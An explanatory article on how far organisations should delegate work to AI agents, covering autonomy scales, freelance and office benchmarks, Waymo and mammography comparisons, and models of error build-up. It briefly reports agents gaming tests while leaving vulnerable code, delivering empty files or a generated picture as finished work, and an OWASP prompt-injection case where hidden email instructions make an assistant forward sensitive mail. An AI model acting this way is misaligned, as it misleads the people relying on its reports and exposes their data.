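# How far organisations should delegate work to AI systems given current error rates

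## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI system, and what is in dispute?

Delegating work to an AI system means having it carry out the work, rather than asking it for advice while a person does the work. Offices first used language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) mostly for advice. Newer products can also open files, run code, fill in forms and send messages. An organisation that buys them has to decide which work to hand over and how much of the result a person must review before anyone relies on it. Delegation is unchecked when the organisation uses the output, or the action takes effect, before any person has reviewed it. Researchers, vendors, regulators and the firms themselves disagree about how widely organisations should allow unchecked delegation while the systems still make mistakes.

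The accounts department of a mid-sized firm checks a month of supplier invoices against the firm's orders and payments, and corrects the ledger where they don't match. It could delegate some of this work to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as files, code, browsers or company software. There are four ways to do this. The agent might only read the invoices and the ledger and list mismatches for the bookkeeper. It might also propose corrections, and she enters the ones she accepts. It might make each entry itself once she approves it. Or it might make entries without her approval, within limits such as a maximum sum, while she reviews exceptions, logs and monthly totals.

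These are the four levels in *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), a release from the business research firm Gartner, which calls them observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. The levels describe what the agent may do, but not what people do with the result. If the finance director copies the list of mismatches into a report to the board and nobody has compared it with the invoices, the firm has delegated without a check, even at the lowest level. A bookkeeper who approves 400 entries in ten minutes has hardly checked them either. Gartner warns of both problems: automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, and approvals that lose their value under time pressure and fatigue.

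Gartner's scale is one of several. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has four levels, as Gartner's scale does, but defines them differently. At the level where the agent operates and a human approves, IMDA's framework requires approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount, whereas Gartner's third level requires it for every action. A firm's report that its agents work with "human approval" is therefore not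 very informative unless it specifies which actions need approval.

### Agents and the authority they receive

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as both IMDA and the AI developer Anthropic acknowledge. A standard textbook definition, cited by Feng and colleagues, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, while IMDA's description adds some independent planning over several steps. The tools and the steps matter most to an organisation, because an agent with tools can enter a mistake in the ledger as well as display it on a screen, and an agent working over several steps makes many small decisions that nobody specified.

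*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task. It points out that this authority comes with discretion over how to do the task, because people give short, incomplete instructions. For example, "Reconcile March" does not specify what to do with a credit note that arrived in April, or whether a difference of two cents needs an entry.

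It is less clear whether responsibility moves as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, which covers agents that delegate to other agents or to people as well as people who delegate to agents. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that the human remains responsible for work the machine carries out. Gartner and IMDA take the same view of organisations that deploy agents. This view fits the invoice example better, because a firm that pays a supplier twice has to get the money back itself.

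### What counts as an error

An error is a result that falls below the standard the organisation would accept, and the error rate is the share of delegated tasks with such a result. The rate depends on what counts as a task and which standard applies, so a vendor and a sceptical customer could honestly quote different rates for the same work. Suppose an agent handles 400 invoices in a month and matches eight of them wrongly. If each invoice is a task, the error rate is 2%. If the task is the whole month's invoices and the standard is a ledger without a single mistake, the agent has failed, and if every month goes the same way its error rate is 100%. If the standard is instead a total within half a per cent of the true figure, the same work may pass every time.

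The choice of test tasks matters as much. If nearly all of the 400 invoices are repeat orders from familiar suppliers, the 2% is a poor guide to a month with a new subsidiary and three foreign currencies.

Standards also differ in whether they cover the agent's conduct. If an agent produces a correct ledger but writes to three suppliers along the way to ask for missing paperwork, someone who grades only the ledger finds no error. Mittal and colleagues would count a failure if the person who delegated the job did not expect such letters, because they define failure by the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the work. Their definition excludes cases in which the agent was unable to do the task. Error rates based on these two standards measure different things, so one cannot be substituted for the other.

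Some errors are obvious, such as a program crash or an empty column, but a silent error leaves the output looking finished and correct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of failures in one working agent system, gives as its archetype a fluent and punctual report about a crisis that never happened. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes coding agents that renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous code in place. An organisation whose standard is "the tests pass" would record such work as a success, so a low error rate can simply mean that the standard was easy to meet.

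Even a well-specified error rate is an average. If the month's eight wrong matches all involve credit notes, the firm can send credit notes to a person, but if they are scattered at random, the bookkeeper still doesn't know where to look. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" for what the average leaves out: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, whether it still works when a date format or a phrase in the instructions changes, whether its stated confidence helps predict failure, and how bad its failures are.

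### Three things that "limiting delegation" can mean

A manager can limit delegation by giving the agent fewer tasks, such as handling only invoices from domestic suppliers. She can also have people check more of its work, or narrow its permissions so that it can write to a draft ledger but can't access the bank account. These limits have different effects, though people often argue about them as if they were one thing. Removing the hard invoices changes which errors can arise. More checking catches a larger share of errors but takes more staff time. Narrower permissions reduce the damage one error can do, but don't make the agent less error-prone.

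*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software security body OWASP, similarly separates the causes of harmful actions into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through an add-on that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The firm could install an add-on that only reads mail, give the add-on read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every message. The first two remove the danger without requiring human review.

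What an agent can access and how closely people supervise it can vary separately. Feng and colleagues contrast an agent that runs all day unattended with only a calculator with one that has many tools but often stops to ask for the user's feedback. They conclude that the degree of autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the model is. Someone can therefore oppose giving agents access to a bank account but be comfortable letting them work unsupervised in a draft folder.

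### The cautious position

The cautious view is that unchecked delegation should stay narrow until a system has proved reliable at the work it is given. Its proponents argue that agents still fail often enough that an organisation which releases everything they produce will release mistakes, many of which it won't be able to detect from the output. Some of these mistakes will be expensive. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database. Agents also work faster than people can follow, so an error in handling credit notes may reach every subsidiary's ledgers before anyone checks the log.

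Rabanser and colleagues argue that rising test scores do not settle how far to delegate work to an AI system. They take their standard from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure can kill people. Engineers in those fields require consistent behaviour and bounded damage, and do not accept a good average instead. A more capable AI system may still offer neither. Bolling (2026), the founder of an investor-relations technology company, similarly argues in the commentary *When the machine should stop and call a human* that companies have spent two years asking what AI can do and should now ask what to let it do on its own.

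The position also rests on the idea that delegating too early is harder to put right than delegating too late. A firm that waits a year too long has missed some savings but can start the next day, while one that moves too early may lose customer data or a client's trust and may not be able to repair the damage.

### The case against tight limits

The opposing position is that the bookkeeper also makes mistakes, and most likely nobody has ever measured how many. If the firm requires the agent to make no errors but does not measure hers, it holds the agent to a standard that no person meets. On this view, the firm should compare the whole arrangement with the agent to the whole arrangement without it.

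Checking an AI's work takes time and is not dependable. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, weighs the time a person would need for the task against the time it takes to instruct the AI and evaluate its output, and the chance that the output is good enough. If a one-hour task takes thirty minutes to check, half the possible saving is gone even when the output is perfect. For a ten-hour task, several hours spent on the AI's work can still be worth it. IMDA's framework, which does not argue for less oversight, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. And if tired reviewers approve whatever they are shown, the firm pays for checks that catch no errors.

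The last dispute is over where limits on delegation come from. Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that current models could handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. Anthropic sells agents and profits if customers believe this, which is a reason to want independent evidence. But such a gap could plausibly arise from default settings. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting, so a firm that never changed it has a policy that nobody there chose. What firms now allow may reflect such defaults more than any measurement. Gartner also expects overly tight limits to slow delivery and drive "shadow development", in which staff build unchecked tools outside the official ones.

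Both camps hold moderate positions. Anthropic says that people must be able to step in when it matters but need not approve every action, and a cautious manager would not object to an agent that sorts the post.

### What decides between them

The two positions can both be right about different tasks, even when the tasks are in the same department and use the same model. The permissive position suits matching invoices to orders, because a simple program can confirm that the sums agree and the bookkeeper can reverse a wrong entry until the books close. The cautious position suits changing a supplier's bank details, because a fraudulent request looks much like a legitimate one and the money is gone within the day.

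Cases of delegation differ in four ways. The first is how often the AI and the person who would otherwise do the job each make errors. The second is the detection rate, the share of AI errors that a given form of checking catches. The third is the cost of checking, which Tomašev and colleagues note can be high enough for demanding work that a human becomes the cheaper choice. The fourth is the loss per error, meaning the financial loss or other harm that an undetected error causes the organisation and others. Huang and colleagues use similar quantities in a formal model in which a worker does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking.

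Over-delegation then means delegating more than would give the organisation the best result once errors, checking and losses are counted, and under-delegation means delegating less. Their model also shows how over-delegation can happen without anyone being careless. The worker weighs her effort against her own stake in the outcome, but the organisation bears a different loss, so skipping the check can be sensible for her even when it is bad for the organisation. Conversely, a manager could under-delegate because his superiors would blame him for an agent's mistake but would never notice the hours he spent avoiding one.

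Much of the dispute is about what to do while these quantities are unknown. A firm can estimate some of them cheaply by having the agent and the bookkeeper reconcile the same month separately and comparing both with a careful audit. This comparison is much more informative about frequent, small errors than about rare ones. If an agent makes 400 payments and none is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or one payment in 134, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the payments are independent. That possibility would not matter for two-cent differences, but for payments of €50,000 it is a strong reason to have a person approve each payment or to give the agent no access to the bank account.

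## How often do AI systems get whole pieces of work wrong, and how does that compare with people?

A firm that has not compared an AI agent with its own bookkeeper has to start from other people's tests, and the broadest of these have very different results. On complete freelance projects, the best AI system ranked in November 2026 fell short of the professional's work 59% of the time. On shorter office tasks, experts who didn't know which work was the AI's rated it at least as good as a professional's more than 80% of the time. Both figures can be right, because most of the gap comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers accepted as success.

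### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) from work that people had already done, most of it for pay. They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 in total, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours, but half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200.

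Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and must produce everything the client ordered. Three human evaluators then compare its files with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but gave them up because a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

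At the launch in October 2025, the best system was Manus, a commercial agent, which passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models in July 2026. The latest scores come from the 10 November ranking, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The last column of the table converts each rate into a number of projects.

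| Ranking | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), listed as "Gemini Argon 4" | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 17.9% | 43 |
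| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 41.3% | 99 |

Some accounts give Fable 5 a completion rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could assess only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center later corrected the 16.1% figure to 15.8%.

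With 240 projects, small differences between systems, such as the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, mean little. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5.2's true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 48%, which is still far above its rivals' rates and any result from July.

The rise since 2025 is only partly due to better models. At launch the researchers capped spending at $30 a project, and the agents used $2.34 on average. By July each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI system also acted as a demanding client, inspecting the work and returning it for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The 2026 rates therefore describe an agent together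 with an automated checker, and a firm that runs the same model without one should probably expect worse results.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. Nearly everything failed at launch, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every pass, and two of them rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no wrong rejections. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8% among the rejections, so the true automation rate at launch may have been as high as 8%, which would still have been very poor.

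### What the project mix does to the figure

Much of the benchmark consists of design, video, 3D modelling, architecture, audio and game development. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. An agent's failure to draw a ring is weak evidence about whether it can do accounts work such as matching invoices.

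The researchers also excluded content writing because AI systems could already complete many of its projects, which makes the automation rate lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. But they left out work that requires teamwork, conversations with the client or months of waiting for a result too, and some of that would probably have lowered the rate. Welingelichte Kringen rightly warns that 41% of these projects is not 41% of all remote work.

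Within the benchmark, success rates vary widely by kind of work. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, such as separating a voice from its accompaniment or designing a logo. The hardest projects are still those whose files have to agree with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Programming work also fails often. The early successes also came on cheaper projects. Manus passed on 2.5% of projects, but these accounted for only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

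In 2025 most failures were easy to see. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the AI's deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had several of these faults. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators took an average of only 11.4 minutes to judge work that had taken a professional more than a day, though Mazeika and colleagues expected this to change as the AI's work improved.

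By July some failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this silent error and paid for the work.

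The choice of judge affects the measured error rate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its overall pass rate was about the same as that of human judges. On newer models it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A firm could therefore use such a judge to choose between two products, but its pass rate would be a poor basis for deciding how much work to release unchecked.

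### Shorter office tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to ordinary office work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, chosen because they pay a large share of wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales forecast. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

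Experts compare unlabelled work by an AI and by a professional in the expert's own occupation, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 in 83% in March 2026. OpenAI runs the benchmark and sells these two models, which is a reason for some caution about the later figures.

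These win-or-tie rates also don't measure how much of the work was usable. If two equally good professionals went through the same procedure and the experts called a tie in a tenth of cases, each would win or tie 55% of the time, but that would not mean 45% of their work was unusable. Likewise, GPT-5.4's 83% does not mean it has an error rate of 17%. Some of the work that lost was good enough to use, and some that won may have been unusable but better than a poor piece of human work.

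Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how bad the work of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was when it lost to a professional's. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, a label for output such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so between one and two tasks in a hundred ended in catastrophic failure. A manager deciding whether to release such work unchecked would probably care more about this number than about the win rate. But it describes a model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

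Newer models have mostly been ranked in other ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Fable 5 an Elo score of 1932 on its own version of the benchmark, well ahead of Opus 4.8. Elo scores are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, so they show which model tends to do better but not what share of tasks either model gets wrong.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

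Both groups tested GPT-5 in autumn 2025. It won or tied about 40% of the time on GDPval but passed 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. A difference between models cannot explain this gap.

Task length probably explains less of the gap than the kind of work does. The freelance projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates did not fall with project length and, if anything, rose slightly. In software work, by contrast, longer tasks are reliably harder for AI systems, and researchers can summarise a model by its time horizon. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as mostly writing, web search and administration, which are close to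 the work they left out of their own set of projects.

The results also depend on the standard of success. GDPval's experts choose the better of two pieces of work, whereas the freelance evaluators decide whether a client would accept the whole delivery, and are told to fail it as soon as they find a flaw that makes it unusable. If a market report were better written than the professional's but lacked the spreadsheet the client ordered, a GDPval expert could reasonably prefer it, but a freelance evaluator would have to reject it. The freelance evaluators also know which version is the professional's, so prejudice against AI work could lower the AI's success rate, although the researchers told them to forgive flaws that the professional's version shared.

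Context is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two benchmarks, because both provide the instructions and files at the start. It matters more for the gap between benchmarks and office work. The bookkeeper doesn't get a folder with every relevant document and a description of the result, but she knows which supplier always invoices late, and she can ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions so that GPT-5 had to work out more for itself, its results got worse. A firm that gives instructions as short as "Reconcile March" should therefore expect worse results from AI than either benchmark suggests for well-specified work of the same kind.

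### Tests on real research work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on tasks that staff regularly do at their employer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The systems had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers applied the standards they expect of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the scoring criteria on average. Their colleague Anson Ho had tried to automate his own tasks at Epoch in February 2026, and the AI failed all of them.

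A score of 65% here is partial credit, so if each research plan meets two thirds of the criteria, a person still has to work on every plan before anyone can use it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 is the model that passed 41% of the freelance projects.

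In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few for an error rate, but the results suggest that an agent can complete every technical step and still not produce research that an expert would accept. A manager who only checked that the code ran would have missed the problem.

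OpenAI's figures on its own research also show agents relying on human help. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully, more than half had needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. Some of the tasks where people intervened might have succeeded anyway, but an organisation that plans to leave its agents unsupervised can't assume so. An agent's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people intervened.

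The kinds of faults may also be changing. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick writes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). This is one experienced user's impression from using the model before its release. If he is right, a reviewer who mainly checks for invented references will find fewer of the faults that remain.

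### The argument from human error

Supporters of wider delegation can accept these figures and still ask how often people fail at the same work. If the bookkeeper mismatches 3% of invoices and the agent 2%, a firm that rejects the agent because of its errors will have more mismatched invoices.

The Remote Labor Index does not provide a human error rate to compare with the AI one, because the professional's work is the standard and so passes by definition. The sample also favours people. Freelancers sold samples of their past work, and the researchers dropped those that were incomplete or unsuitable, so projects that a freelancer abandoned or a client refused to pay for were unlikely to be included. Fable 5.2 failed 59% of the projects, but nobody knows what share a second freelancer would have failed with the same brief and no chance to ask questions. The researchers could find out by commissioning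 every project again and having evaluators judge the results in the same way. This would cost about $144,000 at the original prices.

In GDPval, experts compared work by AI systems and professionals, and often preferred the AI's. This is probably the best evidence from office work that human work can be the worse option. If experts prefer the AI's version of a care plan, for example, an organisation that insists on a professional's version may be paying more for worse work. However, the experts did not record how often the professional's version was too poor to use, so GDPval does not give a human error rate either.

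AI systems and people with the same error rate can still do different damage, because they make different kinds of error. A freelancer who can't open the client's file will usually say so, while agents in the Remote Labor Index sometimes delivered an empty file as finished work. Ten copies of one agent are also likely to misread the same credit note in the same way, whereas ten bookkeepers tend to make different mistakes. But once a firm has found the fault, it can correct all ten copies in an afternoon, which it couldn't do with ten bookkeepers.

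### Two systems with a record against people

In a few narrow fields, researchers have measured both AI and human performance. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

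The cars drove themselves, and although remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation, they do not steer it. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo employees wrote it, and the company chooses where its cars operate. Serious crashes are also so rare that the 85% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether the cars are better at avoiding deaths.

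The evidence from breast-cancer screening is different because the AI system did much less alone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or moderate scores. Two read those with the highest score, and they could also see the areas that the system had marked. A radiologist therefore read every woman's images, and the only decision left to the AI system without a check was whether a second radiologist should read them too.

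Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same. Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit if the additional ones would never have caused harm, so the researchers also followed the women for two years and counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that reducing radiologists' workload caused many missed cancers.

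The trial also measured how often radiologists miss cancers without AI. Two radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of all the cancers detected either at screening or in the following two years, so they missed about one in four. With AI support, the share found was 80.5%. Requiring the new procedure to miss no cancers would therefore have meant keeping the old one, which missed more.

Both cases support the argument from human error, but only for the tasks the machine did alone. Waymo's record supports delegating driving without human checks in the areas where Waymo operates. The MASAI results support letting an AI system decide which images need a second reader, but they give no direct evidence about letting it dismiss images that no radiologist has seen.

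### Why office work has few such records

People outside the taxi company or the screening clinic usually learn of a failure, because police and insurers record crashes and a missed tumour eventually brings the patient to a doctor. A ledger entry in the wrong account may never be noticed, or the bookkeeper may correct it without telling anyone. To measure the bookkeeper's error rate, the firm would have to pay a second person to redo the work more carefully. Few managers have a reason to do so before an AI agent becomes available, and many employees would take it as an accusation.

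Driving and screening also involve repeating one task millions of times, judged by a standard that outsiders accept. Writing a quarterly report is a different task in every firm, and two managers in the same firm may disagree about whether a given report is good enough, so someone has to judge each one individually. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's ranking page run by Scale Labs, one of its developers, says that human evaluation is slow and expensive, which makes frequent testing difficult even with only 240 projects.

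AI systems are changing so fast that a long study is even less attractive. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its findings on missed cancers in January 2026. The best automation rate in the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November 2026. By the time an office trial as thorough as MASAI published its results, the developer would have replaced the tested model many times. The trial's measurement of the human error rate would stay useful for longer, since people's accuracy at reconciling invoices is unlikely to change much in five years.

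## How do errors build up over long tasks, and can they be foreseen?

An AI agent can have a low error rate on single steps and a high one on a long task when later steps build on earlier ones. To close a month's accounts, for example, an agent reads the bank statement, converts the foreign payments, matches them to invoices, posts the differences and adds up the totals. If it picks the wrong exchange rate early on, it can do everything else correctly and still get the totals wrong.

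The simplest model of how errors build up multiplies the probabilities of getting each step right. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and any mistake makes the task fail. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task in 90% of attempts, but a 100-step task in only 37%. At 95% per step, the success rate for a 20-step task is 36%.

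Checks between steps can greatly reduce the build-up of errors. If a program catches nine in ten mistakes as they happen and the agent corrects them, a success rate of 99% per step rises to 99.9%, and the agent completes 100 steps in about 90% of attempts.

A wrong match on one of 400 invoices does not affect the other 399, so matching them is not a chain of this kind. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. For the invoices, the formula matters only if the firm requires a ledger without a single mistake. At 98% accuracy per invoice, the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000.

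### A constant risk of failure per minute

Few tasks come with a list of steps to count, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same risk of failing in each of those minutes. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

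Ord based the model on METR's data. METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

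In Ord's model, an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, determines its horizon for any other success rate. The horizon for a success probability p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5), which is 0.322 for 80% success and 0.0145 for 99%. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of tasks lasting 3 hours 13 minutes, and 99% of tasks only if they are shorter than nine minutes.

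The best agent in Ord's data had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio was 0.25, close enough to the predicted 0.322 that Ord attributed the difference to noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons for six later models, which are a harder test of the prediction, using figures taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The third column of the table applies Ord's ratio to the figures in the second column.

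| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

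All six models fall short of the prediction, Gemini 3.1 Pro by about a quarter and Opus 4.6 by 70%. For any one model this could be chance. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the predicted 95. The six results are also not independent, because they come from the same tasks. Still, an organisation that used Ord's ratio to estimate the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon would have been too optimistic for all six models.

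The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also affects how much a firm gains from a new model. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is almost two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is only 21 minutes longer. A firm that needs four tasks in five to succeed therefore gained much less from the upgrade than it would expect from the 50% horizon alone.

The Mythos figures are the least certain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Such an error would matter less for the comparison in the table, because the ratio between the two horizons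 would stay the same if all the task times were stretched equally.

### Does the risk change during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of constant risk and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve has an additional number, k, that determines how the risk changes during a task. The risk per minute is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With these values, if an agent and a person have the same 50% horizon, the agent would do better on very short tasks and the person on very long ones.

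The hourly risk of failure can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 1% risk of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% risk per hour. The agent completes about 75% of the one-hour tasks and 51% of the four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same risk, 75% at one hour would mean only about 31% at four hours. The actual figure is higher because the easy tasks are rarely failed even at four hours, and they make up nearly all of the four-hour tasks that the agent completes. A manager therefore can't infer from such data that the risk within a given task falls once the agent has worked well for an hour.

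Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot rule it out. Constant, falling and rising risks can all produce exactly the same curve whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models in the table.

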